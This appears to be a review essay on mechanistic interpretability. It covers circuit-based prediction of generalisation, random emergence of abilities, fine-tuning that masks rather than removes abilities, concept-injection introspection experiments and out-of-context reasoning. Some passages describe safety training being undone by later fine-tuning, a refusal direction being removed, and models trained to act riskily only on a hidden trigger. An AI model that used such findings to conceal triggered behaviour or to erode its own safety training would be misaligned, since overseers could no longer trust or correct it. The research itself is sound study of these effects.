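Knowing how a model was trained was more useful than looking inside it if the researchers had already seen models trained in the same way. For new settings, the training details were almost useless, while the attention patterns still helped. But the predictor in the second row did not need information about how brackets work. It used measures such as how much attention goes to the end of the string, and did slightly better than predictions based on the hierarchical heads.

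The researchers repeated the test with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows sentence structure moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb picks "doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules. In 59 models, a head in the first three layers attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76% of these models followed sentence structure on new ones. The figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models (67%) followed sentence structure, with or without such a head, so finding the head raises the odds only moderately. As a way of ranking the models, this test had an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

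### Symptom or cause?

A head that marks misplaced closing brackets seems to be part of a nesting algorithm. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the attention patterns in the bracket models with uniform attention to all earlier tokens. The hierarchical heads come in two types. "Violation-detecting" heads always attend more to the positions that break the nesting condition. "Sign-matching" heads do so only if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the positions that satisfy the condition.

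The ablation made models with violation-detecting heads worse at nesting, as expected, but it made models with sign-matching heads better. Sign-matching heads are common in models that nest, yet they seem to interfere with the rule. Ablating heads one at a time had the same effects, but smaller. In the question models, removing the heads that predicted the rule changed almost nothing.

The paper's appendix qualifies the bracket result. For the predictions, the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, but in the ablation that showed interference, they sorted them by their behaviour on the new strings. Some heads change type between the two. When the researchers sorted heads by familiar behaviour, ablation tended to make models nest less, whatever the type of the ablated heads. So the bracket experiment does not cleanly show that the heads used for prediction work against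 the rule. The question models are a simpler case of a predictor with no detectable causal role.

The ablations also affected familiar and new inputs very differently. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this fall was weakly correlated with the change on new strings (ρ = 0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the missing attention on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If so, researchers who study a circuit using only familiar inputs may dismiss a component that is important on new ones.

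### Do predictors need to be causes?

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features predict behaviour more robustly, while Li and colleagues predict behaviour from features that may not cause it. These findings don't conflict, because the first concerns different answers from a single model and the second concerns different models.

Within one trained model, a feature can predict which answers are right only if it changes when the model answers wrongly. If the model uses the lower check to reach its answer, damaging that check will often cause an error. A feature that merely accompanies right answers on dollar prices has no such connection, so a new currency sign can change either the feature or the answer without changing the other.

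Across many training runs, a feature can predict which rule a transformer follows if it tends to develop along with that rule. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers although hair colour doesn't affect the drug. The conditions that lead a transformer to follow the nesting rule may also lead it to form a sign-matching head. The head is then good evidence of the rule, even if removing it would help the transformer follow the rule.

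Such a link holds only under the conditions that produce it. When Li and colleagues tested models with a new combination of depth and weight decay, the AUC-ROC of the head rule fell from 0.85 to 0.73, similar to what happened to the correctness probes when the prompts changed. They did not compare their heads with a causal feature as a predictor, so their results do not show that non-causal features are as robust as causal ones. The results do show that a feature can help predict behaviour without causing it. Causal features can also be poor predictors, as with the early-layer directions that control Llama's output but predict its errors poorly.

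The evidence favours monitoring a single deployed model through the features it uses to produce its answers. Someone choosing among many similar training runs could reasonably start with the patterns that distinguish the good runs, as long as the new runs resemble those already tested.

### Circuits that change with the input

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes checking whether a model uses the same circuit for different kinds of input within a task. This approach requires neither a program for the task nor a particular type of head. A model that used a separate method for each length of number, for example, would have no method for some lengths.

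Instead of deciding which connections belong to the circuit, Sun gives every connection $e$ a score, which is the average change in a performance measure $L$ when that connection is ablated:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\setminus e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $M_{\setminus e}$ is the model without the connection. The complete list of scores is a "soft circuit". To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the connections by importance for each and correlates the rankings. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between its subtasks stays above a chosen threshold for every division of the task in a chosen set.

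The first case study divides addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. With a correlation threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits form about five groups. Sums with a longer first number mostly fall into a different group from sums with a longer second number. Sun infers that the model does not treat addition as commutative, and expects its accuracy to depend on the order of the numbers. Accuracy does depend on order, at 70% when a six-digit number comes before a two-digit one and 47% when the order is reversed.

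The groups are less helpful for predicting how large a difference will be. Sums of two numbers of equal length belong to one group, and sums whose lengths differ by one digit belong to another. Moving from the first group to the second by adding a digit to the second number lowers accuracy from 94% to 85% for two-digit numbers, and from 67% to 22% for six-digit numbers. Low accuracy may also make the circuits look different, rather than the reverse, because a connection's importance is hard to measure when the model mostly fails, which makes the scores noisy.

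In the second case study, phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluates expressions such as "not (True)". When "not" is the only operator, brackets never change the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without them. Adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits differed again, but accuracy stayed about the same. Sun considers this difference appropriate because brackets can change the answer when both operators are present. A difference between circuits can therefore be a warning or a good sign, and telling which requires knowing the task well enough to say when the circuit should change.

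In the third study, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. But Sun divided the statements at random, so no subset differed systematically from the others. The result shows that circuits varied less between samples of the same kind of statement, but the study did not test unfamiliar inputs.

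The question has also been tested on image models. *Inside-Out* (2026) derives two measures from the circuits of vision transformers, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterwards. Their correlations with performance on changed images were higher than those of existing measures, by averages of 11.0% and 45.3%. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues scored 48 image models by whether the circuit for each class, such as dogs, stayed the same between photographs and other styles while remaining distinct from the circuits for other classes. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on the similarity of activations. Their mathematical guarantee for the ranking assumes that more accurate models have higher scores,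 which they checked on their models but did not prove.

### Forecasting a failure before it happens

The harder test is to predict from a model's response to one input that it will fail on another, untested input. Li and colleagues point to a rare example, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a model's attention patterns on a counting task to construct a "visual illusion" that should mislead it.

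*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition that applies this test to olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. They must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. In preliminary tests on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's uncertainty while it reasoned reached 69.2% (±10.1 points). Neither baseline uses a known mechanism. The organisers plan to publish the final results in December 2026.

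## Can mechanisms predict when an ability will appear, and in which models?

Li and colleagues' bracket models could learn different rules even when they differed only in their random starting weights. This kind of randomness also affects whether a language model acquires an ability and how early in training it does so. It helps explain why researchers have disagreed about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

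### Jumps in ability

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps mostly come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently. A model with 80% accuracy per token gets about 11% of answers right, and one with 95% gets about 60%, so the score can jump while per-token accuracy improves smoothly. But some abilities still appear suddenly when researchers use continuous scores.

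Plots of ability against model size usually show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy generally rose gradually with size, but the most common accuracy jumped.

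Suppose 40% of training runs learn an ability at one model size and 60% at the next. The most common outcome changes from failure to success, although the probability of success rises by only 20 percentage points. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of finding the ability only in the larger model and a 16% chance of finding it only in the smaller one.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width. But models had to be well above this minimum size before most runs succeeded, so the size at which one run first shows an ability is a poor guide to the size that the ability requires.

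Zhao and colleagues randomised the last attention layer and output matrix of a pre-trained language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, in 80 different ways. They then continued training the resulting models on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. With 5% of questions in the mix, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some models scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence about abilities that arise in pre-training from scratch, because the models shared most of their pre-trained weights and much of what they regained was the answer format.

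### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues studied how the results varied, but not how successful runs differ internally from unsuccessful ones. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined these internal differences in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten training runs with different seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices), and each run has 154 saved checkpoints.

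In the copying task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. A model counted as having the ability if its top prediction was the right token at the end of training, and the ability's first appearance was dated to the first checkpoint where this was true. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different steps for different seeds, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between one checkpoint and the next.

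To find out what had changed, the researchers used a form of activation patching:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and saved the attention weights of each head, the $a_{ij}$ in the formula for an attention head.
2. They ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, replacing one head's attention weights with the saved ones. Everything else, including what the head copies from each position, stayed as it was.
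3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token, leaving out heads whose attention had merely shifted towards the first token of the prompt.
4. They patched the top heads together, up to 16 at a time.

This brought out the ability in a checkpoint that did not yet have it. In the copying example, two heads were enough to produce most of the improvement, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work. One attended to the preceding token and the other to the token the model had to copy. Baherwani and colleagues obtained similar results for repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification (IOI).

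The patching shows that these models lacked the right attention patterns just before the ability appeared, but not that attention was all they had to learn. The two checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the earlier one may already have had the weights needed to use the information the heads brought in. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so we should expect patching them together to help.

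Timing also varied between prompts within a single run. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on seven of the larger models, the top 16 heads for two prompts overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads. They speculate that a model may learn all at once how to copy, but learn separately when to do so. Predicting when a mechanism forms is therefore not enough to predict when a given prompt will work.

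### Why some attention patterns are hard to find

Nobody knows in advance which attention pattern a piece of ordinary text requires. Baherwani and colleagues therefore designed a task, called the linear map, in which they could set the pattern themselves. The model sees $S$ random bits $x$ and has to predict $S$ new ones,

$$x' = Ax \bmod 2$$

where $A$ is a grid of zeros and ones with exactly $s$ ones in each row. If a row has ones in columns 2, 5 and 11, the corresponding new bit is 1 when an odd number of those three input bits are 1. The grid stays the same throughout training, so the model has to discover which bits matter for each answer and attend to them.

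The task is difficult because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve predictions. A model that attends to bits 2 and 5 but misses bit 11 still predicts no better than chance, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. There are $\binom{S}{s}$ possible sets of bits, and the results for a one-layer transformer roughly follow this number.

| Input bits ($S$) | Bits that determine each answer ($s$) | Possible sets | Result after 10,000 steps |
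|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 | little or no progress |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | learned |

For a fixed number of input bits, the hardest patterns use about half of them. But a pattern that uses only three tokens also becomes hard as the text gets longer, because the number of ways to choose three tokens grows from 560 in a text of 16 tokens to about 166 million in a text of 1,000.

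During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell abruptly each time the model learned another row of $A$. The order in which it learned the rows varied between seeds. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores for the right bits, the flat periods disappeared, and the model learned even the task with 16 bits, eight of them relevant, in under 1,000 steps. So the arithmetic was easy once the model attended to the right bits.

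Adding up bits in this way is an unusually unforgiving task, and few predictions about language depend on it, but a second task also supports the result. In this task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, according to one of 256 rules that the model has to infer from the sequence. Longer rows lengthened the flat period, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules had little effect on the flat period. With a bonus for attending to the right cells, the flat period lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

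Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for a useful pattern in each head separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. This would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. But adding layers made the linear-map task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. The number of parameters alone is therefore not enough to predict success, because where they are added also matters.

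### Rates, not individual runs

If this account is right, abilities that require attention to a few distant tokens should appear later, and in a smaller share of training runs, than abilities that depend on nearby tokens. Adding attention heads should raise that share. A developer could use these predictions to decide how many runs to start, or how long to wait before concluding that a run has failed.

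The account does not predict which run will succeed. The outcome depends largely on the starting weights and the order of the data, but no one has shown how to predict it from them without training the model. The account also does not predict when a natural ability will appear, because we cannot count the possible attention patterns for IOI as we can for the linear map. In the Pythia models, the researchers observed the timing first and explained it afterwards. They also tested no model larger than 410 million parameters, and in both artificial tasks the right attention pattern depends on position. An induction head has to find a matching token wherever it occurs, and Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may behave differently.

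They tried to change the timing in one way, by first training models with 160 million parameters on nested brackets or cellular automata. These models tended to start repeating words from the prompt sooner, which fits the benefits of procedural data described earlier. But they showed no consistent gain in continuing numbered lists, and four seeds are few when timing varies so much by chance.

### The same steps, different heads

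The mechanism behind an ability may still change after the ability appears. Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, head 4.6 began to copy the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost its function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. Performance stayed about the same through these changes.

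To check whether the model still followed the same steps, the researchers first worked out the finished circuit, which has the three steps described earlier. Heads that suppress repeated names contribute to the last step. The researchers then used path patching to measure how much of the relevant effect each step accounted for. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They were also high in the larger models, and they did not change sharply when individual heads gained or lost their functions. The shares could have fallen when the heads changed, so this is good evidence that the steps stay the same even when different heads carry them out.

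The steps vary somewhat between models, though. The larger models use duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model does not. Heads that suppress repeated names help Pythia but hurt GPT-2 by lowering the score of the right name. A list of heads is therefore likely to go out of date during training, but a description of what the heads do may still apply. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models, all trained on the same data, and tested the stability of the steps on a single task.

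### Three models that solve IOI

Models from different families may differ more. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compares Pythia 1B with two models trained on other data, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs in a layer. All three models give the right name a higher score than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of IOI prompts.

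The comparison involves selecting heads by their attention pattern, removing them, and measuring the change in how often the model's top answer is the right name. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (from 90.4%) | OLMo 1B (from 87.8%) | OLMoE 1B-7B (from 58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the preceding token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
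| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different pattern matters most in each model. The models also differ in how they do the greater-than task, although all three normally do it almost perfectly. Removing the five attention heads that attend most selectively to the start year lowers accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and about 1 in OLMo.

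This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that heads that copy the right name matter in Pythia models both smaller and larger than this one, but the two studies chose heads differently. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal hurt performance, while the comparison kept any head with the right attention pattern. Redundancy may also hide the later steps in Pythia 1B. When the heads that attend to either name were removed together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model slightly preferred the wrong name. The table shows that the heads that matter most in one model may not matter most in another, but it isn't enough to show that the models follow different steps.

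Accuracy can also fail to show an effect. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed the top answer but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

Each model comes from one training run, so some of the variation may come from the seed rather than the architecture or data. In OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous token mattered most on three of the four tasks, and the paper proposes that other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral, will show the same dependence. If another such model relied mainly on task-specific heads for several of these tasks, that would count against the proposal.

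### Does fine-tuning create abilities or cover them?

Most models in use are trained further after pre-training. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether this stage creates new abilities or adjusts existing ones. In their controlled tasks, fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability and usually added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, that made the ability seem to have changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task where the hidden ability was useful, that ability returned within a few training steps.

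A mechanism may therefore remain after the behaviour has gone. Fine-tuning that stops a model from answering certain questions may leave the circuit for answering them intact, and later training on seemingly unrelated data could bring the answers back. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally undo a model's safety training this way.

The quick return of an ability is evidence that it was hidden only if a model that never had the ability learns it more slowly. Otherwise the task may just be easy to learn. Veitsman and colleagues' copying experiments also fit the idea that fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms, since fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened heads that the model already had. But "rarely" allows for exceptions, and training on procedural tasks is much simpler than the long training that turns a language model into an assistant.

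### What would two models have to share?

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers mean different things by "the same circuit". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways that mechanisms in two models can correspond. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to induction heads, which Trott considers promising candidates for generalisation.

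| Correspondence | What the models share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | parts that do the same job | found in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | the stage of training at which the parts form | similar course of development |
| Positional | the layer, or relative depth, of the parts | similar relative depth |
| Relational | connections to other kinds of part | work with previous-token heads, by definition |
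| Configurational | a region of weights or activations | no evidence given |

Trott considers only functional correspondence necessary, but thinks the other kinds of correspondence strengthen the case that two circuits are alike. A claim should also specify the architecture, starting weights and training data of the models it covers. Otherwise, people may assume that a finding about GPT-2 holds for all models, which is like assuming that a psychology result from one group of students holds for everyone.

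As a test case, Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The score for a head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that goes from token $i$ to the one before. In all four sizes, strong heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. The heads' positions were less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest ones were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

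Trott found regular timing and Baherwani and colleagues found random timing in the same model family, possibly because they measured different things. Attending to the preceding token is about the simplest useful pattern, and Trott measured only the attention, not whether the model used it. Copying a string needs at least two patterns that work together. If learning is a search, easy patterns should appear at about the same time in every run, while the timing of harder ones should vary. A study of many patterns of known difficulty in the same runs could check this.

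Trott also suggests that mechanisms are likely to recur if they operate directly on tokens and clearly help to predict the next one. Induction heads fit this description better than heads for a particular kind of sentence. This can help researchers decide where to look, but it does not yet give the probability that a particular model has a particular circuit. Trott hopes for a classification of models that predicts which of them will share mechanisms, and in which of the five ways.

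### The extrapolator's circle

To apply a circuit found in one model to another, we need some reason to believe that the second model has the same mechanism. The obvious way to check is to trace the mechanism in the second model, but once we have done that, we no longer need the first. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. It also arises when biologists use animals to predict how a substance will affect people.

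Steel answers that a partial comparison can be enough. Researchers need to check only the stages where the two mechanisms are likely to differ. They can often skip earlier stages if any important difference there would also show up in a later stage they check.

Someone who knew the IOI circuit in a small Pythia model could test whether inhibition heads steer the copying heads in a larger one. If they do, weakening the inhibition heads' signal should make the larger model favour the wrong name, even on kinds of sentence for which nobody has traced the circuit. This test takes less work than mapping the whole circuit, although the researcher still has to find the relevant heads.

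Checking whether a mechanism carries over to another model works only if we know where the models are likely to differ. Existing comparisons within the Pythia family give some guidance, for example that the smaller model lacks duplicate-token heads. We know much less about how Pythia differs from OLMoE. The check also has to be causal. In Pythia 1B, some heads attend strongly to the right name, but removing them improves performance, so someone who looked only at attention would have wrongly concluded that the usual copying heads were essential.

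Trott argues that even if automated tools could trace the circuit in every new model, researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. Tracing also cannot be used on a model that does not exist yet, so a forecast for that model has to come from earlier runs. All ten of the 410-million-parameter Pythia models learned to copy, which is a good reason to expect that an eleventh would. But ten successes in ten runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%, and that estimate covers only models with the same architecture and training data.

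## What explains models' reports about their own internal states and training?

Researchers cannot check a model's description of its own internal state against the prompt, as they can when it copies a string or adds two numbers. The model could be imitating the many descriptions of inner life in its training text. Lindsey (2025) addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's internal state in a known way and then asking the model about it.

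### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey calls the technique concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations $a$ just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream $h$ at one layer while the model answered a different prompt:

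$$v_{\text{bread}} = a(\text{bread}) - \operatorname{mean}_{w}\, a(w), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The second prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning that concept. Without the last condition, a model could write "bread" for no apparent reason and then infer the injection from its own text.

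Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network). In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey uses "introspective awareness" in a functional sense, without addressing subjective experience. A model shows it if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

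- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description would change if the state were different.
- **Internality.** The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in this state, instead of translating the state directly into words.

The experiment tests the first three, but its evidence for the fourth is indirect, as Lindsey acknowledges. An injected "bread" vector could easily make a model output "bread", but that does not explain why the model first answers yes when asked about injections.

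Lindsey tested whether the vector simply turns any "no" into a "yes" by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" did not rise. Alternatively, the vector may push the model to talk about bread, and claiming an injection gives it a way to do so. When the prompt also invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

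The model can also detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. When Lindsey subtracted a concept vector instead of adding it, Opus 4.1 reported the injection about as often, but the concepts it named followed no discernible pattern.

### Gates that hold back a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models detect concepts injected into them, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The researchers injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 and first tested whether a single direction could explain which ones the model detected. In 23.3% of the pairs sampled from the easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors and the negative of that difference each triggered detection when added. A threshold along a single direction could not produce this result, because opposite vectors shift the model's activations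 in opposite ways along that direction.

Using transcoders, the researchers found two kinds of MLP feature that together can. "Gate" features promote the answer "No". They are active by default and become less active when a strong injection pushes the residual stream either way. "Evidence carriers" become more active as an injection pushes the stream in the direction each prefers, and they suppress the gates. In a simplified case with one axis, where $s$ is the size and sign of the push and $b$ is the gate's default activity,

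$$e_+ = \max(0, s), \qquad e_- = \max(0, -s), \qquad \text{gate} = \max(0,\; b - e_+ - e_-) = \max(0,\; b - |s|)$$

A feature could not respond this way by itself, because its activation can only rise or only fall as $s$ increases. The network needs an intermediate step for much the same reason that Claude 3.5 Haiku needs features for pairs of digits when it adds.

Causal tests support this account. Resetting the top gates to their normal values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed values into a run without an injection made the model report an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. Removing all the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activation, but removing a few had little effect on detection. The circuit has hundreds of thousands of carriers, which makes it far less compact than the greater-than circuit. Naming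 the injected concept relies largely on other parts of the network.

The result may not hold for every model. The paper cites Godet, who found that injections pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much on control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who attribute some but not all detections to the injection making the preceding text look unusual to the model.

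### When does the ability appear in training?

The base version of Gemma, which has had only pre-training, could not tell when a thought had been injected. It claimed to detect one on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without. The finished model's rate on trials with an injection was 39% at the same layer, so without control trials, researchers could easily have concluded that the ability comes from pre-training.

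To find when the ability appears during training, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose checkpoints from each stage are public. After pre-training, its developers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

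| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Official checkpoint after SFT | −11.5 |
| Official checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| SFT checkpoint, then imitation of the preferred responses only | −13.5 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model, then DPO without SFT | +8.4 |

The contrast between better and worse responses seems to matter more than their subject. Removing any one type of data did not eliminate the ability, and each type alone produced it to some extent. The ability is still incidental, because the preference data was not built to teach models to detect injections, but it does not come from pre-training alone. Someone who examined only the finished model would find the same gates and could wrongly attribute them to next-token prediction.

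In Gemma, the main gate responds much more weakly to injections before post-training, which suggests that post-training builds part of the circuit. The study does not explain how. Much of what the circuit uses probably comes from pre-training, since 5,000 preference pairs seem too few to create hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers from scratch.

Post-training can also hide the ability. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A single vector trained on 400 concepts to improve the reports raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 other concepts, with no false alarms. Although this second gain came from direct training, it shows that a low score under ordinary prompting can greatly underestimate what a small change would bring out.

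### Predicting its own first word

A model can make a correct statement about itself without examining its internal state. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions, teaching it to produce randomly generated labels as the first or second word of its answers. They then asked it questions that were not in the training data, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model became better at predicting the labels it had learned to produce.

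Naphade and colleagues explain that the model learned to associate each prompt with a label, and used the same association when asked about its answer to that prompt. They consider this a plausible origin for introspective abilities in current models. But a model that repeated the label whenever it saw the prompt would also pass the test, especially since the researchers restricted its output to the 50 possible labels. Asking the fine-tuned model what first word a different model would produce could help distinguish self-knowledge from such repetition. If it gave the same label, its answer about itself would be no evidence of self-knowledge.

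The same study looks for a mechanism in the larger Qwen3-32B. The researchers asked it either to decide an ethical dilemma immediately or to predict what it would decide after reasoning step by step. In layer 60, attention from the last token was more spread out when the model predicted its later decision. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate decision accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. But the prompts differed in wording, so the pattern may not be specific to self-prediction.

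### Which facts came first?

*Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis at Cambridge, studies two incidental ("implicit") capabilities that arise during fine-tuning. In one experiment, statements in the fine-tuning data carried random strings as tags. Some tags marked statements that helped predict other text, and the model learned which tags these were. In later training, it absorbed new statements with these tags more strongly and was more likely to answer related questions as if the statements were true. The loss treated all statements identically, so the difference came from what the model had already learned.

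In another experiment, Krasheninnikov fine-tuned models on several datasets in sequence. The average activations for the datasets lay along one direction in exactly the order of training, and linear probes distinguished early from late stages with about 90% accuracy. The models recorded this order without being trained to, but they could report the stage at which they had seen a name only after further fine-tuning for that purpose. As with other probes, 90% accuracy does not mean that the models use the information in ordinary tasks.

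### One vector instead of an inference

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The model may later identify the city as Tokyo and answer other questions about Tokyo, although no training example gave the city's real name. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses information from fine-tuning that is absent from its prompt. The model appears to combine clues from its training examples to infer which city it is.

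Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simpler explanation for several such cases in Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights $W$ fixed and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside them. Apart from a constant scale, a component's output changes from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + BAx$$

The added term could point in many directions, depending on the input $x$. Wang and colleagues compared it across 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along the same line, so fine-tuning had learned $BAx \approx c(x)\,v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $c(x)$ is a number.

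They then trained a single vector without the matrices. It performed at least as well as LoRA on tasks involving cities, numerical functions, and risky or safe choices. In the choice task, they trained a model to pick the riskier (or safer) option without labelling which was which, then tested whether it could describe its attitude to risk. Using the logit lens, they found that the vector for safe choices was associated with "cautious" and with words for "reduce" in several languages.

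Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents risk and many of its circuits use this representation. A vector that activates the representation would therefore change both the model's choices and its description of itself. The evidence is weaker for cities and functions, whose vectors were not interpretable. Training on the same function with different random seeds produced vectors that were not very similar, which means that many vectors can have the same effect.

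### What the simpler mechanism leads us to expect

If a model had inferred from its training that it takes risks, we might also expect it to notice when it does so. If training merely added a push towards risk, we would have little reason to expect the model to know about exceptions. The push should also affect anything that depends on the concept of risk, perhaps even the model's description of someone else, so asking the model to describe both itself and an unrelated person would help distinguish the two accounts.

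Wang and colleagues tested one kind of exception by training models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models learned this behavior almost perfectly but did worse than the original model when asked about the trigger. This fits the simpler account, but Betley and colleagues had obtained better reports from other models, so the set-up may have caused the failure.

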